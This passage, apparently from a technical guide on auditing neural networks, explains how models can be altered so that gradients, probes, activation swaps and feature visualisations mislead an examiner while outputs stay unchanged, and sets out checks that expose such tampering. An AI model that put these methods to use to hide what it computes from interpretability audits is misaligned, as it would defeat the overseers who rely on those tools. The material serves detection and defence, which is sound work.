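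1. Choose changes that ordinary data contain. In a sentence, replace a word with another that fits. In the loan data, change income and taxes together.
2. Multiply the gradient for each part of the input by the change in that part, and add up the products. The total is the gradient's forecast.
3. Run the model on the changed input and record the actual change in the output.
4. Compare forecasts and measurements over many changes.
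5. Rank the features by the measured effect of a typical change, and compare this ranking with the gradient's.
6. Repeat the test on reference models.

For step 4, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a standard measure, infidelity, which is the average squared difference between the predicted and measured changes in output. This measure detects the ripple. When x falls from 1 to 0.9, the gradient predicts that the output will fall by 0.76, but it actually falls by 0.20, as it would without the ripple.

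The altered loan model passes step 4 because its forecasts are exact for every change that a real applicant could make. Only the ranking in step 5 reveals the distortion. Anders and colleagues code gender as 1 or −1 and scale income so that the highest is 1. With this coding, switching gender changes the score by 1.8, while moving from the lowest to the highest income, with matching taxes, changes it by about 0.1. Gender has a much larger effect than income, but the gradient ranks it last.

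Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, applied a measured-effect test to image classifiers that they had altered to give misleading attribution maps. They erased pixels from 10,000 images in the order of importance given by each model's map. Following the altered model's map degraded the predictions less than erasing pixels at random. Following the original model's map degraded both models' predictions almost equally. The altered model therefore still used much the same pixels as the original, although its map highlighted different ones.

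An examiner without the original model can still run the comparison with random pixels. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes another version for text, which deletes words from the most to the least important and then in the opposite order. If the scores are informative, the model's confidence should fall much sooner when the most important words are deleted first.

Heo and colleagues also added noise to the weights, which can expose a cancelling pair. The noise did not expose their alteration, because the original and altered models lost accuracy at a similar rate.

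Test results can be misleading if the gradient decides which changes to test. One common analysis repeatedly deletes the word with the lowest gradient score for as long as the prediction stays the same, and treats the remaining words as the important ones. Wang and colleagues tried it on a sentiment classifier whose side network favoured very common words such as "the". The share of sentences reduced to only such words rose from 4.8% to 28.3%. The analysis checked the model's actual prediction after each deletion, but it used the misleading gradient to choose which word to delete.

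The test needs one run per change. Trying ten replacements for each word of a 20-word sentence takes 200 runs, compared with one backward pass for the gradient.

Finding changes that the model can handle normally is a greater difficulty. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) holds that a faithful attribution must predict the measured effects of a set of changes, and that the model's training must have covered such changes. It argues that gradients fail the first requirement, while methods that blank out parts of the input fail the second, because the model never saw blanked inputs in training. *ICE* (2026) tested seven language models in six languages and found in all of them that faithfulness scores depended on how words were removed. An examiner should therefore repeat the test with at least two kinds of replacement for the removed words.

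### How often ordinary models fail the comparison

A gap between the effect predicted from a gradient and the measured effect does not prove tampering. Much of the evidence on ordinary models comes from attribution patching, a shortcut for estimating the effect of replacing a component's activation with its value on another input. Researchers multiply the change in the activation by the gradient instead of rerunning the model for each replacement. The pruning scores that multiply a weight by its gradient use the same approximation.

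*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) compared these forecasts with measured effects for the blocks of ordinary units in GPT-2 Large and found almost no correlation (0.006). *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) made the same comparison on two models that control robots and found a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5. Nobody had tampered with any of these models to mislead an examiner. One reference model's result is therefore a poor guide to a model with a different design, so the baseline has to come from close relatives of the suspect model.

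Sometimes the forecast is wrong only in size. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the forecasts accounted for 27% of the variation in the measured effects and tended to be about twice as large. In one case the researchers traced, the output changed quickly at first, then more slowly as the activation approached its replacement value, so the initial slope overstated the total effect.

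One remedy for such curves is to account for how fast the gradient itself changes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) tests this kind of correction on models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The basic version takes two backward passes per attention head and prompt instead of one. It suits an output that bends gently, but it makes the forecast much worse for the ripple. The second derivative at x = 1 is about −8,300, so the corrected forecast is that the output falls by 42 when x falls by 0.1, while it actually falls by 0.20. Still, a correction much larger than the original forecast is a useful warning that the gradient is accurate only over a very short distance.

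Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaced the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction's score back through the layers by fixed rules. This raised the correlation in GPT-2 Large from 0.006 to 0.956. But better accuracy in an ordinary model does not make the method safer against planted components. Relevance propagation can give different scores to networks that compute the same function, so a component might change the scores even if it has no effect on the output for any input. Heo and colleagues misled relevance propagation in their experiments, as did Anders and colleagues.

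Attributions that don't use gradients can fail the comparison too. *reward-lens* (2026) studied reward models, which score the answers of language models during training. It compared each component's direct contribution to the score with the effect of replacing that component's activation. None of the six rank correlations was above 0.3, and three were negative. Late blocks of ordinary units had the largest direct contributions, but replacing their activations had almost no effect.

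### Comparing gradients with methods that use none

Some attribution methods use only the model's outputs, so a misleading gradient cannot affect them directly. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear formula to the results. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature to different combinations of the other features. Wang and colleagues expected their side network to affect neither method.

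1. Score the parts of an input with the gradient and with a method that uses only outputs.
2. Compare the two rankings, especially the highest-ranked features, over a large set of inputs.
3. Where they disagree, change the disputed features in a realistic way and measure the effect.
4. Compare the rate of disagreement with that of reference models.

For the biography classifier, step 3 could be to swap "he" and "she" and their related forms throughout each text and count how many predictions change. If many change, the model uses gender, even if the gradient indicates otherwise.

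The number of runs depends on how many combinations of words the examiner tests. Deleting the words of a 20-word sentence one at a time takes 20 runs in addition to the original. An exact SHAP calculation that tests every combination takes 2²⁰ runs, or about a million, so in practice examiners test a sample of the combinations. Single deletions miss effects that words share. If a review calls a film "wonderful" and "brilliant", removing either word may leave the prediction unchanged even though the model relies on both.

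These methods can also fail because the altered inputs are unrealistic. For an applicant with an income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2, a simple method might measure the effect of taxes by replacing 0.2 with another applicant's 0.1 and keeping the income the same. The altered loan model's score then rises by 100, compared with 1.8 for switching gender. The method ranks taxes first for the same reason the gradient does, even though it doesn't use the gradient. Treating income and taxes as one feature solves the problem here, but with images or text it is much harder to tell which features have to change together.

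A developer can also try to mislead these methods. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that misled LIME and SHAP, and they expect that every method can be misled by a technique specific to it. Agreement between two rankings is therefore reassuring only if the methods behind them don't share a weakness.

### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated Gradients scores each feature by multiplying the difference between its input and baseline values by its average gradient along the straight line between the baseline and the input. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the input and the baseline.

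1. Choose a baseline, such as a black image or a sentence in which every word's vector is zero. Choose a second one to check the result.
2. Place evenly spaced points on the line from the baseline to the input, and compute the gradient at each.
3. Average the gradients and multiply by the difference between input and baseline.
4. Add up the scores. If the total differs from the change in output between baseline and input, use more points.
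5. Compare the ranking with the plain gradient's, and do the same for reference models.

For the ripple model with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the exact score is 2.008. The ripple contributes 0.008 of this, compared with 5.6 of the plain gradient of 7.6. Its steep rises and falls cancel along the path, leaving only the small difference between its values at the two ends. This probably explains why the side network, whose outputs were nearly uniform, had so little effect on Integrated Gradients. If the real model's own scores are also small, the distortion matters more because the remaining difference is larger relative to them.

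Step 4 matters because coarse sampling can miss the cancellation. With ten points, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the score for the ripple model is 0.26 instead of 2.008. The ripple goes through 159 cycles between 0 and 1, and ten points are too few to capture them. Wang and colleagues used ten steps and found that other numbers made little difference in their case. Each point requires one backward pass, so a check with 300 points takes 300 times as much compute as a plain gradient.

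Integrated Gradients doesn't help with the loan model, because that model's gradient is the same everywhere and averaging it changes nothing. For a man with an income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2, a baseline of zero gives scores of 0.9 for gender, about 200 for income and −200 for taxes. The income and taxes scores almost cancel, but a ranking by size puts both far above gender. Adding up the scores of features that always move together gives income and taxes a combined score of 0.05. Anders and colleagues also misled Integrated Gradients in their image experiments.

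The choice of baseline can create or remove an effect. If the baseline for a male applicant is another man, the score for gender is zero because the two applicants don't differ in gender. If the baseline is a woman, the score is 1.8. Both scores are correct for their baselines, but an examiner looking for gender bias has to choose a baseline of the other gender.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit on methods that are linear and whose scores add up to the change in output, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. When used to infer how a model behaves near an input, these methods can do no better than random guessing, provided the class of possible models is moderately rich. For example, suppose a model has one input, x, and its output climbs from 0 to 3 as x goes from 0 to 0.9, then drops to 2 at x = 1. With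 a baseline of x = 0, Integrated Gradients gives x = 1 a score of +2, although a small increase in x near 1 lowers the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it.

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input instead of along a line, and it works only if the noise is wide enough. Averaging over noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the ripple's slope by e^(−(1000σ)²/2), which removes only 0.5% of the distortion at σ = 0.0001 but 99% at σ = 0.003. The method requires one backward pass per noisy copy, and wide noise produces inputs unlike any in the data.

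The experiments differ on how much protection SmoothGrad offers. Heo and colleagues had to give up about ten points of top-5 accuracy (the share of images with the right label among the model's five best guesses) to make its results convincingly misleading on an image classifier. Wang and colleagues made its results misleading on text with no loss of accuracy. A normal-looking SmoothGrad result is therefore weak evidence, but the method is still worth running at several noise levels, because a ranking that changes sharply with the noise level needs an explanation.

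### Keeping only the directions that the data take

The theorem of Anders and colleagues suggests another remedy. If two models have equal outputs on the data, their gradients can differ only in directions in which the data don't vary. The examiner can remove those directions from the gradient. What remains, the tangent projection, must be the same for both models.

1. Find the directions in which the data vary near the input. One way is to collect its nearest neighbours in the training data and fit a flat surface through them.
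2. Check that these directions describe the data well, for example by reconstructing the input from them.
3. Project the gradient onto these directions.
4. Compare the ranking before and after projection, and compare the size of the change with that in reference models.

In the loan data, applicants vary in gender and along the direction (0, 1, 0.4), in which taxes rise by 0.4 for each unit of income. To project a gradient onto this direction, we first multiply the matching entries, add the products and divide by the direction's squared length, 1 + 0.16 = 1.16. This gives 0.1/1.16 = 0.086 for the original model and (400.1 − 400)/1.16 = 0.086 for the altered one. We then multiply the direction by 0.086 and put gender back in, which gives about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both models, with gender accounting for 88% of this gradient.

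The calculation is very sensitive to errors in the directions, and the larger the distortion, the more precisely the examiner has to know them. If the examiner estimates the tax rate as 0.401 instead of 0.4, the original model's projected gradient hardly changes, but the altered model's becomes (0.9, −0.78, −0.31), because 400.1 − 401 is −0.9. Gender's share drops to 45%, and income appears to count against an applicant.

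Estimating these directions can also take a lot of computation. Nearest neighbours were enough for FashionMNIST, which has many similar pictures. In CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, an image's nearest neighbours were often entirely different pictures. Anders and colleagues had to train autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, and derive the directions from them. This took about 48 hours on four GPUs, and they describe the task as computationally demanding and challenging for larger images. They also tried to manipulate the projected gradients directly, and found this considerably harder than manipulating the plain ones.

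Projection does not remove the ripple, because the data vary along its direction. The examiner needs a measured-effect test or a path average to handle it.

Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) extended the theorem from inputs to activations in language models in *How to track your tangent space*. They studied the J-lens, a recent gradient-based reading introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens averages the rate at which a model's final layer responds to changes in an earlier activation, and uses the result to translate that activation into words. The activations that occur in use also fill only part of the available space. Mackey and colleagues prove that the averaged rates can differ by any amount in directions the activations don't always take, even when the model's outputs are identical. A normal J-lens reading therefore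 can't establish what a model is computing if someone had a reason to influence it.

Tangent projection did not solve the problem. In three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the projected J-lens performed substantially worse than the full one, which means that much of the useful information lay in the directions that projection removes. In the middle and later layers, the projected rates for different activations point in different directions and largely cancel when averaged. Mackey and colleagues attribute the worse performance partly to this cancellation. They suggest that it also helps explain why projection worked for Anders and colleagues, who applied it mainly to inputs. Projection also relies on the discarded part of the gradient being unimportant, which is not true for this diagnostic.

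The method used to estimate the directions also matters. Mackey and colleagues trained a small network in which they could work out the true directions. Following directions forward from the input through the layers recovered the true ones almost perfectly, while fitting a surface to neighbouring activations gave a noisy result.

### Checks from research on adversarial examples

Research on adversarial examples offers further tests. An adversarial example is an input with a change too small for a person to notice that makes a model give a wrong answer. The usual way to find one is to follow the gradient in small steps. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine of the many proposed defences that seemed to stop this search, and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless. Adversarial examples still existed, and better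 searches overcame six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of such gradients:

- A search that takes one big step succeeds more often than one that takes many small steps.
- A search without access to the gradient beats one that uses it.
- The gradient search sometimes fails even when it may change the input without limit.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
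- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

All five indicate that following the gradient is a poor way to change the output. The tests require a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps per search, and they suggest drawing at least 100,000 random samples around an input.

These checks can catch a distortion like the one Wang and colleagues produced. In their original sentiment classifier, a gradient-guided search changed the prediction for 31.7% of sentences by swapping a single word. With the side network, the search needed two swaps to change a similar share, 31.4%, because it usually wasted one on the first word. A search that tries every position without using the gradient would avoid that mistake, and its better result would be the second warning sign.

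The altered loan model would pass this test, because a gradient search would raise the income and cut the taxes, and the score would rise sharply. To expose the distortion, the examiner has to restrict the search to inputs that could belong to real applicants.

Passing all five checks is weak evidence in other cases too. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the warning signs. The noise seemed to raise an image classifier's accuracy on attacked images from 50.9% to 60.6%. But when they averaged 25 noisy gradients at each step of the attack, accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the classifier weaker. They recommend adding gradient averaging to the checks, but warn that even this may not cover every case.

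Useless gradients can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found gradients of exactly zero in ordinary classifiers trained on images from ballot papers, and traced them to the limits of computer arithmetic. If one logit exceeds the other by 110, the less likely answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸. That is too small for the usual 32-bit format, so both the probability and the gradient of the loss become zero. An examiner who finds zero gradients should recompute them from the difference between the logits before suspecting that someone caused them deliberately.

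## Testing whether activations and probe readings reflect what the model uses

High probe accuracy shows that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the outputs depend on it. In the toy network, a linear probe can recover x from either of the two extra units as well as from the real one, although the two extra units together contribute nothing to the output. An examiner can test whether the model uses the information by checking how much of the accuracy comes from the probe itself, by erasing the information, or by swapping its value between two inputs. Synthetic images and similarity scores also describe activations, but they need separate checks.

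### Present but unused

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts objects in images, treating each image patch as a token. In the final layers, probes could read the total count from a single object's token with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that token's activation with one from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement could change the answer from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count poorly there. Huang and Chang suggest that attention collects information from the object tokens in the middle layers but no longer does so in the final ones. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images, but they tested only one model.

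Language models also contain information they don't use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer, using only trials where the model had chosen the wrong answer. The probe still found the right answer 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the rate expected by chance. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that linear methods could recover a concept's category in all four models it tested. In Qwen3 14B, however, changing the directions that carried this information often had little effect on the predicted words.

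### The same function with different activations

Simple algebra explains part of this gap. A network with one input, one hidden unit and no ReLU can compute 2x with weights of 1 and 2, or with weights of 100 and 0.02. The hidden activation is x in the first case and 100x in the second, but the output is the same.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyzes how far this freedom extends in two-layer linear networks, which compute W₂W₁x. W₁ maps the input to the hidden layer, and W₂ maps the hidden layer to the output. Many pairs of matrices reach the lowest possible training error. Braun and colleagues sorted these pairs into four types and asked whether the training data determine the similarity matrix of the hidden activations.

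| Type of solution | What it keeps as small as possible, besides the training error | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | almost free |
| Least-squares | the combined map W₂W₁ | almost free |
| Minimum representation norm | the hidden activations and W₂ | fixed by the data |
| Minimum weight norm | W₁ and W₂ | fixed by the data |

The general solutions leave the hidden activations so free that they could be made to trace the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task perfectly. In the two constrained types of solution, the activations can still rotate or reflect as a whole, but this doesn't affect their similarities.

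Requiring robustness to noise in the weights restricts which activations the network can have, because large activations amplify errors in the next layer's weights. Suppose each weight in the small network shifts at random with a standard deviation of 0.01. At x = 1, the output then varies by about 0.01·√(w₁² + w₂²), which is 0.022 for weights of 1 and 2 but 1.0 for weights of 100 and 0.02. The most robust choice is √2 for both weights, or −√2 for both, so the activation is fixed except for its sign. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that, with suitably scaled noise, only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimize the expected error. Noise in the inputs doesn't restrict the activations this way, because the error it causes depends only on the product W₂W₁.

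Trained networks may not be exactly at this optimum, and the theorem covers only linear networks, so Braun and colleagues also ran simulations with ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits. They compared trained networks with altered versions that computed the same outputs for every training image. Most of the alterations, including ones that added unused units, made the networks more sensitive to weight noise. Alterations along input directions absent from the training images did not affect sensitivity to weight noise but made the networks sensitive to input noise. Anyone using the weight-noise test for cancelling pairs should therefore add noise to the inputs as well.

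The same freedom makes it risky to use one model's probe on another. When Braun and colleagues gradually changed a linear network's weights while keeping its function the same, a linear decoder trained at the start quickly became inaccurate. A probe trained on a reference model can therefore fail on a suspect model even if both compute exactly the same outputs.

### Information is usable only by a particular reader

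Whether a property can be read from activations also depends on the probe. Suppose two units each have an activation of 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and the property is whether the two activations differ. The average activations are (0.5, 0.5) whether or not they differ, so no linear probe can get a lower average log loss than it would by always giving a probability of 50%. A probe with a few hidden units can recover the property perfectly.

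Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, capture this difference by measuring usable information, which is how much a given family of readers can reduce its average log loss by using the activations. The two units provide 0 bits of usable information to linear readers and 1 bit to readers with enough hidden units. Two layers that look different to a limited reader can therefore be equivalent for a more flexible one.

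An examiner needs to know what information in an activation the model's later layers use. Those layers have fixed weights, but a probe learns new weights, so the probe can use information that the later layers don't. A probe that is too simple can also miss information that those layers use, which is one possible reason for the poor readings in the middle layers of the counting model.

### Control tasks

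Before asking whether the model uses a property, the examiner should check that the probe didn't learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

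| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can memorise so much that its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

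The control labels should preserve any shortcut the examiner suspects the probe of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore trained control probes on the real labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls. On AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the average advantage was 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 and 0.284 in Llama 3.1.

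The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real and random labels, as a way to tell whether the probe's accuracy reflects the model. This relies on the assumption that a model's activations can't help with random labels, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions. If the activations identify each word clearly, for example, a probe can easily memorise a tag for each word. One probe in the paper scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe tested, although another test in the paper had indicated the opposite.

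A control task can't detect an inert component that carries real information. If a planted component encoded the true part of speech of every word, a probe would read it with high selectivity even if no later layer used it. To find out whether the model uses the information, the examiner has to change the activations.

### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing a property and measuring the output:

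1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses, by projecting the activations onto the remaining ones.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the model on the altered activations and measure the output change.
5. Repeat step 4 after removing the same number of random directions.

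They applied this to the last hidden layer of BERT, which has 768 dimensions. With intact activations, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. This figure is high because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between words | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
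| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT's final predictions depend on part-of-speech information, since removing it does far more damage than removing random directions. Probes can easily read where phrases start and end, but removing that information makes no difference to the predictions, perhaps because only earlier layers use it. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removal, though six is a small sample.

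The random control matters most for grammatical relations. Removing them lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing random directions lowered it by 82, because only 30 of the 768 dimensions were left. Elazar and colleagues added a second control, in which they gave the removed property back as a separate input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy then rose above its original level for names and both phrase boundaries, but recovered to only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing those had deleted other information too.

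The result also depended on whether the words that BERT had to predict were visible. When they were hidden, its accuracy on intact activations was 57.7%. Removing the directions for phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing those for phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. A direction that has no effect when the word is visible can therefore have a small effect when the word is hidden.

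A newer method, *LEACE* (2023), removes a property from activations with less damage to other information. *LEACE* proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the property, and it gives a formula for the smallest change that makes these averages equal. For a property with k values, this change affects at most k − 1 directions. That is at most 11 directions instead of 264 for the 12 parts of speech, and one instead of 36 for the start of a phrase, which has two values.

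The guarantee covers only linear readers. In the two-unit example, the averages are already equal, so the formula changes nothing, but a later layer with ReLU units could still recover the property. A later layer could also recompute an erased property from other information, so *LEACE* applies the formula to every layer in turn to measure how much a whole model relies on a property.

After any such change, the examiner should check what it did. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) does this with separately trained probes, which should no longer detect the target property but should read other properties as before. If the probes still detect the target, an unchanged output doesn't show that the model ignores it. If other properties have disappeared too, their loss could be what changed the output, so the change doesn't show that the model uses the target.

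### A probe that weights unused features

A probe's direction can mix information that the model uses with information that it ignores. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe's direction, and separately by the size of their effect on the model's choice between "True" and "False", estimated from the gradient. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

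The researchers then removed groups of features and measured both the output and the probe's reading. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The probe's reading, by contrast, shifted by 24% when they removed the probe-only features and by 5% when they removed the shared ones.

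The probe-only features thus changed the diagnostic a lot but the outputs only a little, in a model that nobody had tampered with. They still affected the outputs somewhat, since they flipped more answers than random features did. The gap between the shared and probe-only features also narrowed, to 12.2% versus 8.5%, when the researchers chose features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The autoencoder reproduces the activations imperfectly, so its features may also miss some of what the model uses.

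### Swapping a value between two inputs

Erasure can put the model in an unfamiliar state, much as zero ablation can. Instead of deleting a property, an examiner can run the model on input B but set the activation along one direction to its value on input A. If p is the activation's projection onto a direction v of length 1, the altered activation is

h_B + (p_A − p_B)·v.

If the output then changes to match input A, v appears to carry the difference between the inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this inference can fail. Their example is a network that has three hidden units and returns its input x unchanged. A carrier unit copies x and passes it to the output with weight 1. A spare unit also copies x, but its output weight is 0. A dormant unit is always 0, but its output weight is 2.

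Suppose input B is 1, input A is 5, and v points equally along the spare and dormant units. The swap raises both units by 2. The spare unit goes from 1 to 3, the dormant unit goes from 0 to 2, and the carrier unit stays at 1. The output becomes 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, the same as for input A. This happens even though the spare unit never affects the output and the dormant unit never varies in normal use, because the swap takes the difference between the inputs from the spare unit and writes part of it to the dormant one.

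To expose this, the examiner splits v into the part the next layer uses and the part it does not use. If the spare and dormant units form one component and the carrier runs alongside it, the used part lies along the dormant unit and the unused part lies along the spare unit. Swapping either unit's value alone changes nothing, because the dormant unit's value is 0 for both inputs and the spare unit's output weight is 0. The effect appears only when a single direction combines the two units.

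Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on a task in which one of two people gives something away and the model has to name the other. They searched for directions that carry the order in which the names appear, one in a block of ordinary units and one in the residual stream. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. At 100% the average preference is gone, and above that the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

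| What the researchers swapped | Block of ordinary units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components use | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that they ignore | 0% | 13.9% |

Removing the ignored part preserves most of the residual-stream direction's effect but eliminates most of the other direction's. Swapping the whole block slightly strengthens the correct answer. The block has 3,072 hidden units but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on its output, and a search for an effective direction can exploit variation in them. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction even after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

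The split is harder to make in the residual stream because many later components take it as input, and together they use every dimension. Makelov and colleagues counted only the dimensions used by three attention heads known to matter for the task. Someone who doesn't know which components matter would need another way to choose them.

### The dispute over subspace swaps

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Some of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. Wu and colleagues argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so even a faithful direction can have a large component that has no effect on those layers.

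Their main example is the carrier unit. If all three hidden units count as one component, the split divides the carrier's direction into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that does not, (0, −0.4, 0.8), with the units in the order spare, dormant, carrier. Swapping along only the first part moves the output from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the way to 5. The test therefore seems to reject the one direction that the network uses.

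This result depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues rescale each part to length 1 before swapping. In this example, rescaling moves the output all the way to 5, although Wu, Geiger and colleagues expected it to make the mismatch worse. Rescaling does the same for the misleading direction, so the test doesn't distinguish the two directions when all three units are in one component. The test works only if the carrier counts as a separate component.

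Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction in their example is artificial, because rotating the hidden layer can make the misleading direction serve as the carrier. They argue that such a rotation in a real transformer would have to mix separate components. They also describe the effect as two directions that normally cancel. One combination of the spare and dormant units adds x to the output, and another subtracts x. Swapping only one stops them from cancelling, just as removing one unit of the toy network's cancelling pair does.

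Wu, Geiger and colleagues also criticise the measurements. The direction in the block of ordinary units changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They add that lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing about 50% of the preference, although the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often share one signal, so a component that consistently removes half of the preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also object that, in a further experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so the directions probably wouldn't generalise.

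The two groups nearly agree on whether the block is inert for this task. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the search, the best direction in the residual stream changed the prediction in about 70% of cases, compared with 4% for the block. They concluded that the block carries hardly any information about the order of the names.

An examiner who uses such a swap as evidence can take four precautions:

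1. Find the direction on one set of inputs and test it on another, with different names and sentence patterns.
2. Swap the component's whole activation as well. If only the single direction has an effect, the component probably doesn't carry the property in normal use.
3. Split the direction, swap each part, and state which components count as later readers.
4. Report both the average change in preference and the share of predictions that change.

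### Units that respond only to the diagnostic's inputs

Some diagnostics use inputs that differ greatly from real data. Feature visualisation, for example, starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it step by step until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. People then look at the image to guess what the unit detects.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered one layer of the image classifier ResNet-50 so that all 512 of its units gave almost the same visualisation, without changing the classifier's accuracy on its validation images. The alteration relied on silent units, which have zero activation on every training image. Synthetic images usually activate a network much more strongly than photographs do, so a unit can be silent on photographs and still control the visualisation. The researchers conclude that feature visualisation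 is not a reliable tool for auditing a model that someone else has trained.

One check is to look for units that respond to the diagnostic's inputs but never to data:

1. Run the model on a large, varied sample of real inputs and record each unit's highest activation.
2. Run it on the inputs that the diagnostic uses, including intermediate images if the diagnostic builds its images in steps.
3. List the units that are silent on the real inputs and active on the diagnostic's inputs. For activation functions that rarely give exactly zero, list the units that go far above their highest value on real inputs.
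4. Remove the listed units together, and measure both the output change and the diagnostic change.
5. Do the same for reference models.

Step 5 needs the baseline because visualisation pushes every unit towards extreme values, so ordinary units will also appear on the list. A unit that is inactive on a sample may still be active on other data. The check can also be useful for probes. If a probe's training sentences all follow an artificial template, a component that responds only to the template could control the probe's reading but stay inactive in ordinary use.

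Geirhos and colleagues also proposed comparing the paths that synthetic and natural images take through the network. An image made by visualising the "cat" output unit should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. In each layer, they compute the rank correlation between the activations for two images, then rescale it so that photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. If two cat photographs correlate at 0.6, a cat and an aeroplane at 0.2, and a cat photograph and the synthetic cat at 0.3, the synthetic cat's score is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 0.25.

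An ordinary model can score low on this test. In an unmodified Inception-V1, another image classifier, the score was close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A low score therefore shows that the visualisation is a poor guide to how the network processes photographs, but not that anyone tampered with the network. Geirhos and colleagues stress that a high score does not guarantee that the visualisation is reliable.

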